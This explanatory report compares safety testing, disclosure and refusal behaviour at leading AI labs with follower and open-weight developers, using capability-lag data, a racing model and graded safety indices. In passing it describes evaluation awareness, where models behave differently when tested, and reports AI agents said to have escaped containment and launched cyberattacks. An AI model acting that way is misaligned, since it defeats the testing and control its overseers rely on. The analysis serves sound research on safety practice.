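# Safety practices of fast-follower and open-weight AI developers compared with leading laboratories

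## Who is compared with whom, and what counts as care

General-purpose AI models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A few companies build the most capable ones, and a larger group follows some months behind. Each company must decide how much to test a model before release, what to tell the public about it, and which requests to train it to refuse. Differences in these decisions matter to arguments about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid.

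Some of those arguments assume that once a leading company has built a model with a dangerous ability, the companies just behind it will have a similar model within months and will be less careful with it. Caution by the leading companies would then do little more than delay the danger. The Next Web's headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* summarizes this view. It is fairly easy to check how quickly the others catch up, but harder to check whether they are less careful, because writers on the subject use "behind" and "open" almost interchangeably and mean several different things by "careful".

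### Leaders, followers and open weights

The leading laboratories are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). In 2025 and 2026, their models have set the frontier, the highest level of ability available to the public. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's position has been the least steady of the three, and Argon brought the company closer to the front than it had been since February.

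A fast follower is a developer whose best model trails the frontier by roughly a year or less. On a strict reading, Google was a fast follower for part of 2026, which shows that a developer's rank can change within a few months.

Openness is a separate matter. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to an input, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Full open source would also include the training code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

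Being a follower and releasing open weights are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. Mozilla noted that on 1 September 2026 the top four models in a widely used ranking were closed and the next four were open. But xAI, the maker of Grok, is a follower with closed models, and a leading laboratory can also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

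Meta now sells access to its most capable models and publishes the weights of a less capable one. The company became known in this field for Llama, a series of open-weight models that began in 2023. On 12 October 2026 it announced its most capable models so far in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and it offers them through its own API and its coding product. Three days later, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it published the weights of a model from its earlier Muse Spark line. Meta describes Muse Wonder as a frontier model with state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. If independent testers agree, Meta is only slightly behind the leading laboratories.

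| Developer | Position | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Leading | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed |
| OpenAI | Leading | GPT-6 Astra | Closed |
| OpenAI | Leading | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Open |
| xAI | Follower | Grok series | Closed |
| Meta | Follower | Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Closed |
| Meta | Follower | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open |
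| Amazon | Follower | Ergo (December 2026) | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Follower | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Open |
| Z.ai | Follower | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open |
| DeepSeek | Follower | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open |
| Alibaba | Follower | Qwen3 family (April 2025) | Open |
| Mistral | Follower | Mistral series (from September 2023) | Open |

Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the rest of the followers are American. A finding about "open-weight developers" is therefore often also about Chinese companies, and it takes some care to tell whether releasing weights or being based in China explains the result.

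### The current lag

Open-weight developers are close behind the leading laboratories. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model since its release on 1 December, was 177 days behind. Several of the best-known open releases since 2024 had similar gaps, coming out between two and six months behind the closed models of their day.

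For an argument about danger, how far open-weight models lag in a dangerous skill matters more than how far they lag in general ability, and the lag in cybersecurity looks somewhat longer than the general one. Epoch AI's Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

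Mantell and Stewart report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Taken at face value, they mean that a level of hacking skill OpenAI offered in March only through its own service was available as a public download by August. From then on, any safeguards OpenAI had placed on that skill covered only one of several ways to get it.

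So the claim about speed holds up well for open-weight models. None of these figures covers the closed followers, xAI among them.

### Three meanings of "less careful"

A company can be less careful than its rivals by testing less, publishing fewer safety documents, or releasing more permissive models, which more readily do harmful things when asked. This report does not count publishing weights as a lack of care in itself. Publishing them changes which protections can work, but people who have thought hard about risk disagree over when it is reckless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, and that keeping other models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

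Testing is the first step. The tests most relevant to catastrophic risk are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A tester might ask the model expert questions about handling viruses, or place it in a simulated company network and record how far it gets. In a more elaborate test, called an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another with, for instance, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has the capability, so testers commonly switch safeguards off or work around them.

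A subtler obstacle is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested. The model may then behave differently in the test than it does afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such awareness as increasingly common and warns that testing could miss dangerous abilities as a result. Companies run many of the tests themselves, but they can also bring in outside firms or a government body, chiefly UK AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

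Developers mainly publish two kinds of safety document. A system card, also called a model card, comes out with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Cards range from a few paragraphs to book length. A safety framework is written in advance and covers a company's models in general. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what the company will do when a model reaches them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses red lines to mark outcomes a developer must never allow and yellow lines to mark early-warning signs that call for stronger protection. Frameworks are no longer limited to the three leaders. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

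Permissiveness is a property of the released model. Researchers usually measure it by sending the model a set of harmful requests and recording the share it answers, called the compliance rate. Some researchers send the requests plainly, while others use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a novel. A model can refuse most plain requests and still answer many jailbreaks, so a compliance rate means little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers used.

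It also matters whether testers examined a model or a system. Bengio and colleagues define a system as a model combined with other components, such as content filters and a chat window, into something people can use. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model, most often by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Whoever hosts the model runs system-level safeguards around it: filters that block certain questions or answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on the accounts responsible.

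The developer of a closed model controls both its training and the filtering around it, while the developer of an open model controls only the training, and users with the right skills can undo even that. At its launch, Muse Spark Open was available through seven hosting platforms, each of which can decide what to filter. Someone who downloads the model can run it at home with no filter at all, and Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers are enough to do so. Meta gave the model additional safety training for this reason. Anyone who compares Claude, reached through Anthropic's service, with an open-weight model running on a laboratory's own machines is comparing a model protected by training and filtering with one protected by training alone. This comparison may fairly represent what a malicious user would encounter, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model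 to refuse.

### How the three come apart

If testing, publishing and strictness always went together, it would hardly matter which of them a study measured. They do not.

Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests thoroughly in private and publishes nothing from one that runs no tests. A missing system card is therefore good evidence about a company's openness with the public but much weaker evidence about its testing. The release of Muse Spark Open is a mild example of this problem. Meta published a model card on the day of release and reported that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its safety framework and that the model had met the thresholds for release. But it made the weights available before the full evaluation report, so outsiders had to take part of the testing on trust until the report came out.

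Z.ai looks more careful when judged by its documents than by its model's refusals. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework (Tse and colleagues) that openly describes the dangers of releasing model weights, as Z.ai does. Once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor how people use a model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Yet GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety non-profit SaferAI, as The Next Web reported. (Dual-use knowledge can serve both legitimate research and weapons work.) The framework came out five months after the model and offers methods to open-weight developers in general, so Z.ai did not break a promise.

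A developer that tests its models thoroughly may still have good reason not to make them strict. If tests show that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, there is little reason to make it refuse chemistry questions, and strict refusals would mostly hinder chemists doing legitimate work. A developer can also train a model to refuse many requests without ever measuring how much harmful help it could give. Careful developers base their safeguards on test results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A high compliance rate therefore counts heavily against a developer only when the model is capable enough for its answers to matter. GLM-5.2 probably is that capable, since The Next Web places it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude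 Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

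## Three views on whether followers are less careful

People who study these companies disagree about what records like Z.ai's show. Some conclude that developers behind the frontier are less careful than the leaders. Others think followers are about as careful as their models require but document less of what they do. A third group thinks the ranking hardly matters, because the leaders build the most dangerous systems and no company is careful enough.

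### Followers take less care

In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry between the United States and China, Anthropic acknowledges that more and more researchers in Chinese laboratories worry about AI risk, but judges that their companies' safety practices still fall short of American ones. That would matter, according to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because if one developer paused to add protections and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to plan for.

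Anthropic sells models that compete with the ones it criticizes. In the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged accusations that it wanted to ban such models to protect its business, and he denied that it had ever advocated a ban. A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the premises closely. These are that followers are under pressure to catch up, that they have small safety teams, and that they believe the leader has already created the risk.

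Followers are under pressure to release quickly because their models sell partly on how close they come to the frontier, and that appeal fades within weeks. For a developer about three months behind, as Moonshot is, one more month of testing before release would lengthen the lag by about a third. But leaders are also under pressure, from each other and from followers. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push both American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent safety measures. This would make developers less careful in general, but it doesn't follow, without some further premise, that followers would be less careful than leaders.

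The size of safety teams could supply that premise. Much of the cost of a dangerous-capability evaluation does not depend on the company's size, since an uplift study needs about as many participants and specialists for a start-up's model as for Google's. A company short of chips also has to take computing time away from training to run tests, and Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as short of both chips and revenue. This explanation fits Moonshot and Z.ai fairly well but fits Meta, Amazon and Alibaba badly, because they could afford any test the leaders run. If those three also turn out to be lax, a lack of resources would not explain it.

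The belief that the leader has already created the risk assumes that one more release adds little. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports a related argument from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. Stoica is arguing against restrictions on American companies, but a follower can apply the same reasoning to its own release. The reasoning is sound if an equally capable model is already free to download, but not if the earlier model is available only behind its maker's filters, because the follower would then be the first to release a comparable model without them.

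### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to catch up mathematically, and economists still build on it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

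A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. When *e* is 1, the team values a rival's safe success no more than a disaster, so it cares only about winning safely itself.

Suppose that enmity is at this maximum and that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. The team wants to maximize its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its win is safe. The second of these is just *s*. The first depends on what the rivals do, so Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If every rival's safety is the same fraction of its capability, the chance of outscoring any one of them is proportional to *c* − *s*, and there are *n* − 1 of them to beat. The team therefore maximizes

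*s*(*c* − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹

The maximum is where *c* − *s* = (*n* − 1)*s*, which gives *s* = *c*/*n*. Since safety cannot exceed 1, a team whose capability is *n* or more takes every precaution. The paper's general formula, *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), gives the same result when *e* is 1.

With two teams, then, each sets its safety at half its capability. Let capabilities range from 0 to 2, and give the leader 1.6 and the follower 0.8. The leader chooses a safety of 0.8 and the follower 0.4. The follower does not know how strong its rival is, and its options look like this:

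| Follower's safety | Its estimated chance of winning | Its chance of winning safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 12% |

The follower does best at 0.4. Extra risk hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team probably won't, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The claim that followers take less care therefore follows from self-interest and a weaker starting position alone.

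In this equilibrium, the follower's 60% chance of disaster doesn't affect the outcome, because the more capable team always wins (here by 0.8 to 0.4) and only the winner's safety counts. The harm comes from the leader, which reduces its safety in response to rivals. It would choose a safety of 1 with no competitors, 0.8 with one unseen rival, and 0.32 with four. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the probability of disaster is one in three with two teams and two in three with five.

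Armstrong and colleagues also model the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The leader's safety then equals its margin over the second team divided by the enmity *e*. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.8 and full enmity, the leader again chooses 0.8. If the follower improves to 1.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. Public benchmarks make today's industry look more like this version than the one with hidden capabilities, although companies also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot measure. The result is close to Anthropic's warning about neck-and-neck competition. In this model, a follower can make the world more dangerous merely by catching up, however careful it is.

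### Does one winner take all, and does safety cost speed?

Both results depend on there being a single prize. The actual market has room for several companies with comparable models, and Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. If second place pays reasonably well, a follower has less reason to take risks. But its AI model then also reaches users, so its precautions matter in a way they never do in the racing model, and any remaining carelessness does more harm.

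In some newer work, all the firms share the danger, rather than the winner alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a study by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that face a common risk of disaster and can go on racing indefinitely only when that risk is low. On this account, companies that race today might hold back later for selfish reasons. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies an obstacle to agreements to slow down. The longer a firm can keep a new ability private before deploying it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement.

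The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic. In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, he argues from a simple model that companies are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety, because all of them have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. But these options require rivals to bargain with one another and check that the bargain is kept, which would be hard for companies in Hangzhou and San Francisco.

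The other assumption is that safety always slows development. In the racing model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later model of the same kind, also has careful developers incur a cost and move more slowly. Yet some safety work improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Carelessness can also be bad for business. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers discover a developer's disregard for safety and stop using its products. And a follower can copy methods that the leaders have already paid to invent and publish.

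Dangerous-capability evaluations take time and money, but a bank choosing a coding assistant gains little from knowing that someone checked the model's knowledge of virology. So the assumption that safety is a cost looks weakest for everyday reliability and strongest for the precautions that bear most directly on catastrophe.

A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Volunteers played in pairs and chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race.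 The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The finding about falling behind is fragile, because it came from a later, exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in one full version of that analysis but not in another. Neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance was supported. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A rival's last move predicted behaviour more reliably, since players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. Winners also behaved less safely on average than losers, as one might expect when the unsafe option is faster. This fits poorly with the expectation that the most careful developer will be in front.

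### The gap is mostly one of form

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, thinks Western observers have misjudged China. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, he rejects the idea that Beijing does not care about AI safety and that Washington therefore need not either. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and a colleague, the organizers describe Chinese AI safety as much more advanced than people generally appreciate. Neither source claims followers everywhere match the leaders. The broader case is that the visible gap is mostly a difference in how companies approach safety and how much of it they show. That case has to be pieced together from four arguments.

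The most important argument is that testing should be proportionate to capability. Spending three months confirming that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon does not make the model safer, and a start-up that has to pay for those months may never release anything. Leading laboratories accept the principle. Anthropic's framework ties its protections to what a system can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. It also says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and has welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones. By this standard, a follower with less capable models may be right to test less than OpenAI does.

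A follower may also benefit from arriving late. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The makers of Firefox used it to fix almost twenty times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. By the time a follower releases a model with similar skills, defenders have fixed some of the flaws it could find. The follower's release is therefore less dangerous than a public release of Mythos Preview would have been in April.

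Proportionality justifies lighter testing for a weak model, but not for one that is merely weaker than the leaders' models. Suppose that a leader's model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in January, and that a follower is six months behind. In July the follower's model can do the same, so it needs every test that the leader's model needed in January, even though it still trails the frontier by six months. With lags as short as those in 2026, followers lose this justification only a few months after the leaders do.

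A developer also has to know that its model is below the danger line, and the obvious shortcuts are unreliable. General benchmark scores can miss a particular skill. Training compute is easy to measure, but it understates the ability of a model built by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Amodei says distillation has let Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. So even a proportionate policy needs some direct testing of any model near the line, and arguably a wider margin for open weights, since nobody can recall them after a mistake.

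The defenders' head start also helps more in some fields than in others. A lag of six months gives some protection against hackers, because software makers can ship a repair within days. It gives very little against an engineered epidemic. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place.

Some analysts expect governments to base limits on open releases on how risky the models are. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, thinks Beijing may decide that open-weight models are too dangerous to release once their risks approach those of Mythos (Shen, 2026, *South China Morning Post*). If so, China's current tolerance of open releases would reflect a judgement about current models rather than indifference to risk, and someone in China would have to recognise when models reach that level of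 risk.

The second argument is that companies may test their models without publishing the results, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) acknowledges. They may have ordinary reasons for this, such as hiding their methods from competitors. But a private test protects the public only if a bad result would change what the company does, and outsiders can't tell whether it would or whether the test was well designed. When customers care about safety, a developer with reassuring results also has a reason to publish them. A long silence from a company with a very capable model is therefore somewhat suspicious, though far from proof.

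The third argument is that Chinese developers also answer to the state. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resembled those OpenAI, Anthropic and others had made in Seoul seven months earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that a think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and that the industry alliance behind them has drafted pledges that later became the basis of regulation. A Chinese company that signs such a promise can therefore expect officials to take an interest in it. The promises American companies made in Seoul had less state backing.

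However, officials may be interested in other dangers. Singer notes that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and what a company will do if it reaches one, while the Chinese text gives more attention to data security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the standards China's internet regulator issues in the name of AI safety serve the Communist Party's control of information. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state began building a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A company could satisfy all of this without checking whether its model can help with a pathogen.

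*AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, points out that Chinese developers already have to assess their models' safety when they register them, and that regulators could redirect those assessments to severe risks. This is more a reason to expect that Chinese practice could change quickly than evidence about what companies do now. Arguments about Chinese regulators also don't apply to xAI, Meta, Amazon or Mistral.

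The last argument is that open weights let outsiders check a model's safety. Researchers can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission, but academics who study attacks find it hard to get suitable access to closed models, Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge told Hall. The counterargument is that outsiders can start testing only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

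### No company's care is adequate

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would consider much of this irrelevant. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he tells researchers at the leading companies that neither the United States nor China, and none of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. Some recent insiders agree. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on resigning in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly (statement reprinted in full in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*).

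Their case starts from the fact that new dangers usually appear at the frontier of AI development. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* gives examples of AI agents from leading companies that escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions. Bengio told the council that the companies building the most powerful systems admit these systems could be catastrophic but have no convincing technical solution.

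More capable systems also need more care, so the more careful company can have the larger shortfall. In a hypothetical case, a leader's system might need ten units of protection and get seven, while a follower's needs four and gets two. The leader provides more than three times as much protection but still falls further short. Ranking companies by effort therefore wouldn't show which is running the greater risk.

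Critics add that the comparison does harm. Coxon describes Anthropic as understanding the stakes but believing it has to build the technology itself because no one else will act responsibly. Benton reports a similar worry among safety researchers, who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Tse objects to the same reasoning when governments use it. In each case, people justify continuing work that they consider dangerous by saying that others would be less careful. They might be right, but they have a strong motive to believe it, and most of them cannot observe their competitors' internal practices.

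Many people at the leading companies now accept part of this diagnosis. Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, described a July 2026 statement by 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei. They cited intense competitive pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The reply is that a relative gap still matters if followers reach the same capability. In the invented example, the follower's system will also need ten units of protection some months later. If the company still supplies only half of that, it will fall short by five units, compared with the leader's three. So although the leader's shortfall is the bigger problem today, the follower's may overtake it by summer.

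The strength of this reply depends on the danger in question. If the main fear is that a single system will escape control and do irreversible harm, whoever builds the most powerful system first matters most. This is close to the racing model, where only the winner's safety counts. If the main fear is that many people will misuse widely available models, an attacker can choose the least guarded model that is capable enough, and the leaders' precautions do not protect that attacker's targets. Bengio, Benton and Coxon write mostly about the first danger, while arguments about careless followers are strongest for the second.

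The size of the safety gap also affects what a leader achieves by slowing down. If the companies behind it are just as careful, a pause gives everyone more time with little loss of safety. If they are much less careful, it mainly gives defenders a few more months. Anthropic's framework accounts for this uncertainty by making some of its promises to delay now depend on how far ahead it is and how well its competitors protect their models.

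### Where the views part

Much of the dispute turns on facts that someone can check:

1. Do independent graders who apply the same criteria to every company put the leaders clearly ahead? And do the leaders earn good marks, or only better ones?
2. Do followers publish less about safety even when their models are close to the frontier? Proportionality could excuse thin documents for a weak model but not for a strong one.
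3. Do followers test for dangerous capabilities before release, and does anyone outside the company confirm it? If they test thoroughly in private, the gap is largely one of form.
4. Do followers' models help with harmful requests more readily than leaders' models of similar ability, when researchers test them under similar conditions?
5. How much protection is left once a developer releases the weights, and how much does outside scrutiny give back?
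6. Do the leading laboratories keep to their own safety promises when keeping them is expensive? If they do not, a wide lead over the followers is less reassuring than it looks.
7. Where a gap remains, does it follow a company's rank, its openness, its country or the law it operates under? Only a gap that follows rank would support the claim that being behind makes a developer careless.

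## How independent graders rank the companies

An outside panel graded nine AI companies on the same criteria in 2026. It put the three leading laboratories well ahead of the rest but gave no company a good mark. The grades appear in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024.

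The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms (nine) covers scores on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
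- Safety frameworks (four) covers a company's written policy on severe risks, and follows a scheme developed by SaferAI.
- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers what a company tells the public and governments, and its stance on regulation.

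Seven experts in AI research and governance gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew. The institute converted these to the US grade-point scale, which runs from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus shifting the grade by about 0.3. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
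|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
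| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### How large the gap is

The three leaders average 2.32, a C+, and the other six companies average 0.75, a D-. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the leaders, scores 0.69 points higher than Meta, the highest of the followers. Every leader has a better grade than every follower in all six domains, so the leaders would still rank higher if the domains were weighted differently.

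The order among the followers is much less certain. Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores differ by 0.01. xAI has better grades than both in risk assessment and safety frameworks, and it ranks below them mainly because it got an F in current harms. A reader interested only in catastrophic risk could reasonably rank xAI first of the three.

The four followers best known for open weights (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.64, while Meta and xAI average about 0.99. The difference comes entirely from Meta, since xAI's 0.65 is almost the same as the open-weight average. Alibaba only partly fits the open group, because it publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen 3.5 Max, the flagship in the panel's evidence. If it counts as closed, the averages become 0.56 and 0.95. Groups this small can't support much of a conclusion about open-weight developers, and with either grouping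 the difference between open and closed followers is only about a quarter of the difference between followers and leaders.

### Testing, documents and behaviour

The gap between the average leader and the average follower is widest in risk assessment, at about 2.0 points when the letter grades are converted back into numbers. It is about 1.9 points in both information sharing and governance, 1.7 in safety frameworks, 1.4 in current harms and 1.2 in existential safety. These figures are rough because each letter covers a range of scores, and an F can mean anything from zero to almost 0.7.

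In risk assessment, all three leaders got a C+, while four of the six followers (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) got an F. The panel found little of substance to grade at those four. But its evidence on testing came mostly from model cards, so an F may partly reflect a company's failure to disclose its testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The survey helps distinguish the two when companies respond. Z.ai, for instance, replied that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, which is much better evidence than a model card that doesn't mention any. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply.

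All the followers got an F in existential safety, and the leaders did only slightly better. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but rated them above the others for their research and their support of outside researchers.

Current harms is the domain closest to how models behave, and here some followers nearly catch up. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, against a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their benchmark results are better than that comparison suggests. AIR-Bench, a Stanford test, consists of 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies, and a model scores by refusing them:

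| Model | Share of AIR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 94% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 93% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6 Max (preview) | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 78% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 77% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 77% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% |

Most of these requests have little to do with catastrophe, covering matters such as defamation, privacy and surveillance as well as cyberattacks. The same evidence includes a narrower test, made up of expert-level virology questions that specialists had marked as ones a model should refuse. GLM-5.1, which was so strict on AIR-Bench, failed to refuse 98% of them. Its successor, GLM-5.2, refused none of SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks. Not all the leaders did better on virology. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 42% of the questions and GPT-5.5 84%, but the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than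 99%. xAI's Grok 4.3, at 44%, was almost as strict as Claude.

The current-harms grades also reflect things other than model behaviour. The panel had no benchmark scores for Meta's Muse Spark, and one reviewer cited the company's record on child safety, including a jury verdict that cost it $375 million. xAI's F is due in large part to Grok's image generator, which according to one group of researchers produced about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. Reviewers also criticized OpenAI and Google over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged people to kill themselves. These issues are serious, but they are weak evidence of how a company would handle a model that could help make a weapon. They also count more against companies with huge consumer audiences, which probably makes Z.ai look better than it should in comparison with OpenAI.

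### Changes since 2025

The gap has grown since the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. Scores from the July 2025 edition allow a comparison over a full year.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
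| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

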